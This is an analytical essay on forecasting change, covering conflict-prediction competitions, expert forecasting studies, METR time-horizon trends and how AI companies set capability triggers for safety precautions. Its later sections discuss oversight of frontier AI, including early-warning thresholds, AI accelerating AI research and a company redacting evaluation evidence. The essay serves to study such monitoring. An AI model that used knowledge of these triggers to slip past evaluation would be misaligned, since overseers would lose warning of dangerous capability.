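The largest public test of forecasts of change comes from VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, a project of researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Its organizers held a competition because existing systems were good at predicting that a war or a peace would continue, but repeatedly failed to anticipate change. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) explains that the organizers asked for forecasts of changes in deaths, not just levels.

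*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes a contest among fifteen teams. They used data up to August 2020 to make forecasts for each month from October 2020 to March 2021, either for whole African countries or for squares of land about 55 km across. They forecast the change since August in the logarithm of deaths in conflicts involving a state, with 1 added to each count because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Forecasts of level and change are still equivalent after taking logarithms, and in the example above the error is 0.20 for both.

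The organizers scored the entries mainly on squared error. They also devised a score called TADDA, which adds a penalty to the size of the error when a forecast gets the direction wrong. They compared the entries with a no-change baseline and a "benchmark", a machine-learning model that used over 400 variables for countries.

In the main comparison, for October 2020, all the country models beat the benchmark on squared error, but the no-change forecast beat all of them on TADDA. For the small squares, at least one team beat the no-change forecast on TADDA in October 2020, but no model did so on a larger test with data from 2017 to 2019.

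The independent scoring committee distrusted this result and based its awards on squared error. It objected that TADDA favored models that predicted almost no change, and stated that no model could beat the no-change forecast. The organizers replied that beating it was possible in theory.

The penalty in the table shows that the committee was right about the incentive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that deaths will rise by 10 and a 40% chance that they will fall by 10. If she forecasts a rise of f, between 0 and 10, her average error will be 0.6 × (10 − f) + 0.4 × (10 + f), and her average penalty will be 0.4 × f. The total is 10 + 0.2f, which is lowest when f is zero, so her best forecast is no change even though she thinks a rise is more likely than a fall. She would have to be more than two-thirds sure of a rise for forecasting one to lower her total. Without the penalty,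 her best forecast would be a rise of 10. Under squared error it would be a rise of 2, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes.

The organizers also tried a version that treats "no change" as a direction, so that a forecast of no change is wrong when deaths rise or fall. But most months in most places bring no change, and the teams had mostly tuned their models to squared error, so the no-change forecast could have won even if the models had some ability to predict direction. Still, nobody showed, on the score designed for the purpose, that they could predict the direction of a country's violence better than someone who always forecasts no change.

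The models did better on escalation than on de-escalation for both countries and squares, which is more useful for giving warnings than the reverse would be. But the evidence is thin, since it covers only six months and a few wars dominated them. Fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed over 1,300 people in one month, and violence fell steeply in Mozambique after an attack on a militant base. Most of the country models also missed the outbreak of violence in Tanzania in October 2020, when Islamic State fighters crossed the border from Mozambique. Onsets like this, where the count rises from zero, matter most to people trying to prevent wars.

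Averaging all the entries gave better forecasts than the typical entry, but not than the best ones. An average of models, like an average of judges, keeps the errors that most of its members share. After the competition, the committee suggested scoring direction and size separately, so that users can see which a model gets right.

### Forecasting a whole range of outcomes

For its next challenge, in 2023/24, VIEWS switched from forecasts of change to forecasts of level. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, asked 13 teams to forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025 as a probability distribution. They made the switch because most entries in the first competition had lost to the no-change forecast on common measures, and because a single number leaves out what users most need to know. For example, a 99% chance of no deaths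 with a 1% chance of 120 has the same average, 1.2, as a 40% chance of none with a 60% chance of two, but only the first calls for a contingency plan.

A distribution of levels also contains a forecast of direction. Each team submitted its forecast as up to 1,000 draws, or possible death counts. If there were 100 deaths this month and 620 of the 1,000 draws are above 100, the forecast gives a 62% chance of a rise. Users can also work out from the draws how likely a very large rise is.

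The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error, so a forecast of 110 deaths would score 20 if there were 90. A forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 scores 1 if nobody dies and 82 if 101 people do. A forecast that splits its probability equally between 0 and 120 scores 30 in both cases. If 101 deaths occur one time in ten, the first forecast averages 9 and the second 30. Forecasters therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe, unlike with a score that pushes them towards "no change".

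Hegre and colleagues also scored several simple forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, each made with data up to the previous October. The table gives the forecasts' scores for countries.

| Simple forecast | 2018 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24 | 54 | 57 |
| Same as the last known month | 20 | 679 | 158 |
| Any of the last 12 months, equally likely | 14 | 50 | 49 |
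| Any month in any country over 20 years | 24 | 53 | 56 |

The score of a "no change" forecast depends on which past period it uses. Repeating the last known month beat a forecast of universal peace from 2018 to 2020 but did much worse afterwards, when a few wars produced sudden peaks in deaths. If the last known month is one of these peaks, the forecast repeats it for a whole year. A forecast based on the past twelve months treats the peak as only one possibility, and it had the best average score. Judging whether a danger has grown "since last month" raises the same problem, because that month may have been unusual, so a longer reference period makes a steadier baseline.

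In February 2025, before the forecast year had ended, the simple forecast based on the last twelve months led the rankings for both countries and squares, according to PRIO, the Oslo institute. The organizers had added it late, on their scoring committee's advice, but one team had built its entry on the same idea from the start.

Some entries did improve on it in the historical tests. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, report that their models for the small squares beat the simple forecasts on nearly every score, but by small margins. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of the squares recorded any deaths, so even a large gain in the violent places hardly moves the average. When they looked only at countries and years with some violence, their models were clearly ahead. They also note that present systems are much better at predicting where violence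 will break out than when. The history of conflict, the models' most useful information, mostly shows where violence is likely.

The border between Kenya and Somalia illustrates the weakness of relying on history. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the main VIEWS forecast for the first half of 2023 with what happened there. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. The paper's own model, which searches past conflicts for similar patterns, predicted 8 such squares. This is one example, chosen by researchers presenting a rival model, but it shows that a forecast can be roughly right about where the violence is and miss that it is receding.

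### Experts who predicted too much change

Human experts tend to make the opposite mistake. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost twenty years. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, roughly no change, more of something and less of something. Collins gives two examples in notes also titled *Expert Political judgment*. Experts judged whether a government would keep, strengthen or lose its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They rated the likelihood of each outcome out of ten.

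These questions mix direction with level. On the growth question, experts forecast which of three bands the level will fall in, and "no change" covers a band 1.5 points wide. A fall in growth from 3.2% to 1.8% would count as "no change", but a fall from 1.8% to 1.7% would count as "less". The results therefore depend partly on how wide Tetlock made the middle band. But the design let him score experts against someone who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance.

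The experts barely beat that rule. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates but no better on their own subjects than on others. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add that the experts struggled to beat forecasts that projected forward past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators. The popular claim that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts exaggerates the results, they write.

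The experts erred partly by overestimating the probability of change, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Specialists overpredicted rare events more than well-informed non-specialists did, perhaps because knowing a subject well makes it easier to imagine how things could go wrong. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock suggests that television producers also favor forecasts of change. A producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects little to change will probably invite the first, so viewers hear more forecasts of change than the experts as a group would make.

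A forecaster who expects change too often will correctly predict more real increases in danger than others do, but will also raise more false alarms. Her record will look good to anyone who remembers only the increases she predicted correctly.

Tetlock also tested how experts changed their minds after an outcome surprised them. He used Bayes' rule to calculate how far they should move, given the odds they had stated beforehand. He distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If the surprise should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would end up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. Both would move in the right direction, but the hedgehog's shift might be too small for an observer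 to notice.

In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident after being surprised. In a longer review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins mentions one possible cause, which is that few experts of either kind considered how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was wrong. Without that probability they had no likelihood ratio, so they could not tell how strongly an event counted against their view. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and people who believe they predicted an event see no reason to change their minds because of it.

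Experts can predict change better when it is slow and has known causes. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because such changes are uncommon but not extremely rare. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The study was small, and its results would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the specialists would have looked even better, and if there had been a nuclear war, their advantage would have disappeared.

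Economists want to predict the onset of a recession more than any other change. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Forecasters generally knew that a recession year would differ from other years, and they lowered their forecasts faster than in normal years, but they greatly underestimated the downturn until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasters missed recessions equally badly, and both also missed strong booms. An economist who cuts a forecast from 3% growth to 1% when output is about to shrink by 2% has revised in the right direction, but a finance minister who relies on the new figure will still not expect a recession.

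### Small and frequent revisions

Results from the Good Judgment Project are more encouraging about human forecasters. The project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and could revise them until the outcome was known. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions.

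Atanasov and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.5 and a completely wrong one scores 2. To avoid crediting luck, they measured how people revised their forecasts on half of the questions and used those habits to predict accuracy on the other half.

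The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. An average untrained forecaster scored 0.36 (lower is better), about the same as someone who always gave the correct answer a 58% probability. Forecasters whose revisions averaged 10 percentage points scored about 0.33, and those whose revisions averaged 31 points scored about 0.39. Forecasters who made more forecasts per question scored better by a similar margin. After earning the title, "superforecasters", the top 2% each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question with revisions averaging 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the others. They also worked in teams by then, which may account for part of the difference.

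Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, since someone who starts near the right answer has little to correct, so it doesn't follow that revising less makes people more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues checked this by recalculating each person's forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, so people's revisions were about the right size on average.

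Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start but much more accurate by the end, so their revisions must have moved them towards the truth more often than away from it. Those who merely entered the same number again did somewhat worse than others.

These forecasters gave levels, and nobody scored the direction of each revision. The results still help in judging someone who reports that a risk has grown. A forecaster who often makes small revisions probably follows the evidence closely, while a 30-point jump usually means that the earlier estimate was poor, and perhaps that the new one is too. But the questions were usually open for about three months and had clear answers, unlike questions about a catastrophe in 2100.

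### Long-term AI risk and near-term AI progress

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI. Participants estimated the chance of disasters by 2100, including human extinction, and made forecasts about the next few years. They then debated in teams for months, and the organizers paid them for writing persuasive arguments as well as for forecasting.

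The two groups ended far apart on the level of AI risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%, about eight times the odds. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after months of argument.

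By mid-2025, the institute could check participants' forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do by then on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Both groups correctly expected scores to rise, but this deserves little credit because they were forecasting the best score so far, which cannot fall. The only real uncertainty was how fast it would rise, which both groups underestimated.

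| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, although they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Across all the subjects the institute could score, including climate and biology, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on the near-term questions was unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run, so the results do not show whose views on extinction were more accurate.

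If faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, the surprise does bear on the direction of the risk. Suppose both groups judge such fast progress twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. The superforecasters' median would rise from 0.38% to 0.76% and the specialists' from 3% to 5.8%. Like the CIA's analysts in 1969, the groups would agree on the direction but remain just as far apart in odds.

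## Using capability trends to give early warning of dangerous AI

After months of argument, the tournament's superforecasters and AI specialists were about as far apart as before on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The abilities of AI systems are easier to test. Several AI companies have published safety policies that call for stronger precautions once a system gains a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Precautions take time to build, so the companies need some idea of when the ability will arrive. The usual method is to choose a measure of capability, fit a trend to past systems, extend it to the dangerous level, and work back to the date when preparations must start.

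### Measuring AI by how long people take

A trend needs a measure that means the same thing for old systems as for new ones. Most test scores stop being useful after a few years because good systems soon come close to 100%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead grades tasks by how long they take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. The system's *50% time horizon* is the length at which that chance is one half.

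The curve has a simple form:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

Better systems have a higher a, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If b is 0.7, for example, a system with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours will succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, 67% of 20-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 10 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If b is the same for every system, this ratio is too, and the two horizons grow at the same pace.

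A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. When AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

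The figures for other systems come from several sources and are only roughly comparable, because METR changed its tasks and methods over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives o3's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives those of two Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The latest figure is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

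| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible speed-up to a doubling every four months in 2024. After METR revised its tasks, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. Faisal also gives 3.6 months for the trend after METR's latest update, in November 2026.

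The longest horizons are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks, that it often had to guess how long people would take to do them, and that the best systems could already do nearly all of the tasks in the set. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

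Critics doubt that the measure describes ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, derives horizons at 80% success from benchmark scores and finds that they are 33 times the figure OpenAI has published for AI use inside the company and 41 times Google's equivalent. Part of that gap may arise because he converted a different index of capability into METR-style horizons.

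### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the lead time before it reaches a threshold is:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Suppose a company decides that a system able to do 16 weeks of human work would be dangerous, and that present systems can do one week. Capability would have to double four times to reach the threshold. If it doubles every four months, the company has 16 months. If it doubles every seven months, the company has 28.

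An error in the present value has a fairly small effect on the projected date, because the formula takes the value's logarithm. If systems can actually do only half a week of work, the threshold is one doubling further away and the date is one doubling time later. The table applies the same reasoning to some of the larger errors that critics have alleged.

| Present value is too high by a factor of | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
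|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 41 | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would shift by that factor. The factor of 10 comes from *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which argues that METR overstates 80% horizons because it ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. The same analysis concludes that the correction moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, in line with the table.

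An error that multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor is a stable bias, so it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Random error in a single system's horizon has a limited effect on a long trend. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. The doubling time would be 5.5 months at the low end and 3.5 months at the high end, which differ by a factor of only 1.6.

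The remaining uncertainty in the pace matters most when the threshold is far away. If the doubling time might be four months or seven, the lead time for a threshold 16 times the present value is uncertain by 12 months. For a threshold only twice the present value, it is uncertain by three months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in the present value matters more. The two errors matter about equally when the threshold is three times the present value. A company should therefore focus on measuring the pace when it is years from a threshold and on measuring the level when it is close.

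Some errors do change the slope of the trend. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of older systems by less. A 20% correction at one end of the 35-month trend would lengthen the doubling time by about 4%. That is harmless, but it is an example of drift in the measure. ErnestScribbler suggests another possible source of drift, which nobody outside METR can yet test. If stronger professionals did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate the growth of recent systems.

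Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found a larger irregularity. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, although outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Systems improving at a steady rate would appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the uneven difficulty of tenfold increases affects how well past growth predicts the next one.

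Naam also disputes the slope. He argues that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the delay will be longer than the table shows and will keep growing. But four months of data from one company is a short record for estimating a trend.

### Working back to a trigger

The *trigger* is the measured value at which preparations have to start. Suppose the company with the sixteen-week threshold (640 working hours) needs 12 months to build its safeguards and tests its systems every three months. In the worst case, a system passes the trigger just after one test and the company doesn't find out until the next, so the trigger must come 15 months before the threshold. Its value is therefore 640 hours, halved once for each doubling expected in those 15 months.

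| Doubling time | Doublings in 15 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.1 | 145 hours |
| 4 months | 3.8 | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 4.2 | 36 hours |

A small disagreement about the pace of progress can determine whether a warning should already have been given. With systems at a horizon of about 40 hours, the company has plenty of time if the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, the company must start in about a month, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, the company is already late.

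The company must also decide whether to base the alarm on the upper end of the confidence interval or on the central estimate. With a threshold of 48 hours, an alarm based on the upper end would have gone off in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours. An alarm based on the central estimate would not have, because that estimate was 12 hours. At four months per doubling, it would go off about eight months later. Using the upper limit produces more false alarms, and the better choice depends on the consequences of acting too early or too late.

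Forecasters should also expect the trend to surprise them. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, she got the direction right but underestimated the speed.

### Is the pace itself rising?

The lead-time formula assumes a constant doubling time. A rising pace shortens every lead time, so forecasters want to know whether the pace is rising or falling, as well as whether capability is. Changes of pace are harder to measure. In the model of two reports, the estimated change between two dates has a typical error of about 1.4 times the noise in a single report, if there is no drift. Estimating a change of pace takes three dates, because it compares the second change with the first, and the typical error is about 2.4 times that noise. A stable bias still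 cancels, and so does a drift that adds the same amount in each period, as when a test gets steadily easier. The main problems are noise and anything that changes abruptly.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give between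 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

All of these figures are above 1, which indicates that the pace has risen, but the size of the increase varies widely among them. A threshold 24 months away at the old pace would be about 22 months away at 1.1 times that pace, 13 months away at 1.9 times, and 8 months away at 2.9 times.

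Part of the rise could also be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in April 2026, scored well above the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. A jump shortens the lead time once, while a faster pace keeps shortening it. If the jump equalled six months of progress at the old pace, the 24 months shrink to 18. At 1.63 times the old pace, those 18 months of progress take 11 months, close to the 13 months under METR's main estimate.

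Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but that METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers.

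METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups did the same task, the comparison is meaningful even if nobody knows how hard the task is. But this was a pilot with a single task, and METR would have to repeat it with each new model to learn whether the speed-ups are growing.

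Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's estimate of the pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will outperform the best human researchers so clearly that a company would rather rely on AI alone. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the forecasters, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After the report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027.

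### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

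The two statements can both be true, because AI can do a growing share of the work without the pace rising much. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI company's progress comes from computing power and better methods, and finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights those two inputs equally, the rate of finding better methods rises only with the square root of labor. If AI doubled the work researchers got done, they would find better methods 1.4 times as fast. If better methods accounted for half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by only a fifth, which might be hard to distinguish from a steady trend.

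Ideas also get harder to find, so researchers may need more help from AI each year just to keep the same pace. Applied in reverse, Cotra's reasoning implies that researchers must work about ten times as fast for Anthropic's overall pace to double, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that its staff informally report. That figure is very uncertain, and staff may be poor judges of their own speed.

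Kavukcuoglu's remark may also reflect a real change between October and late November, or a different idea of what counts as a contribution. The companies' claims may differ because one company is speeding up while another is not. But the claims are not strictly comparable, because each company relies on its own index and baseline period, and on evidence that outsiders can't see.

### Triggers in company safety policies

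Some companies' rules base the timing of new evaluations on how much a system has changed since the last one. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment when *effective compute* had grown fourfold in areas relevant to risk, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Under its first safety framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

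A company can apply such a rule without knowing how dangerous its system is, but it must compare each system with the last one it evaluated, not the last one it built. If each new model has three times the effective compute of the one before, no model reaches a fourfold increase over its predecessor, but the second model after a test has nine times as much as the tested one. Warning analysts made the same mistake when they compared Soviet troop positions only with those of the previous week.

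A rule about change can prompt an evaluation, but it doesn't specify what to do about the result. Companies therefore also define absolute capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before release if a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold is a judgment of level, so it has the same difficulties as other such judgments.

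An absolute trigger can also be set at the wrong point. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate research. A trigger set at full automation would come too late to warn of that acceleration.

A trigger based on the pace of progress requires a judgment of level as well as direction. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Similarly, one measure for the most serious category in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Everyone who accepts METR's figures agrees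 that Anthropic's pace has risen, but whether it has doubled is close to a toss-up, since the central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic's statements changed as the estimates approached that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. Cotra thought that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold,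 based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The word "expect" in the policy lets the company act on a forecast before the doubling shows up in its data. It also makes the trigger harder for outsiders to check. They can compare an observed speed-up with benchmark scores, but a company's expectation rests on unreleased models and internal plans. If the trigger included both the forecast and the measurements behind it, outsiders could see how much of the warning came from each.

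### When capability rises and risk does not

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, state the common view that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks", but the level of danger also depends on who can use a system, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims can defend themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because such a threshold is meant to give notice while the risk is still low.

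Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempted attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with help from a new model. If safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers from getting that help, the average chance of success is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%. If better defenses then block three of every ten attacks that would have succeeded, the chance falls to 0.98%. The risk per attempt is then slightly lower than before the model existed, even though AI has become much more capable of helping attackers.

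Risk can also rise without any gain in capability, for example if a developer publishes a model that it had kept to a few customers, or if attackers find a way around the model's safeguards. A developer tracking only the capability trend would miss such a rise. One can infer the direction of risk from the direction of capability only by assuming that access, safeguards and defenses do not change enough to matter.

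### Experts' estimates if a capability exists

Researchers can make that assumption explicit by asking experts for conditional estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen orders and customers.

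The three answers separate capability from risk. They imply that the specialists expected the capability to multiply the danger by about five, and the precautions to remove most of that increase. A specialist whose estimates are all three times too high would still get the ratios between them right, but one who exaggerates only the dangers of AI would not. Epidemics of this kind are too rare for anyone to check the ratios against outcomes.

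Conditional estimates also show what evidence should change a forecast. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach the virology benchmark until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that had developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had probably reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By their own answers, the specialists who were relying on the later date should have raised their estimate of the present risk about fivefold, unless they thought the precautions were already in place. The test could show that they had misjudged when the capability would arrive, but not whether the capability makes an epidemic five times as likely.

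## Reading a rise in reported AI incidents

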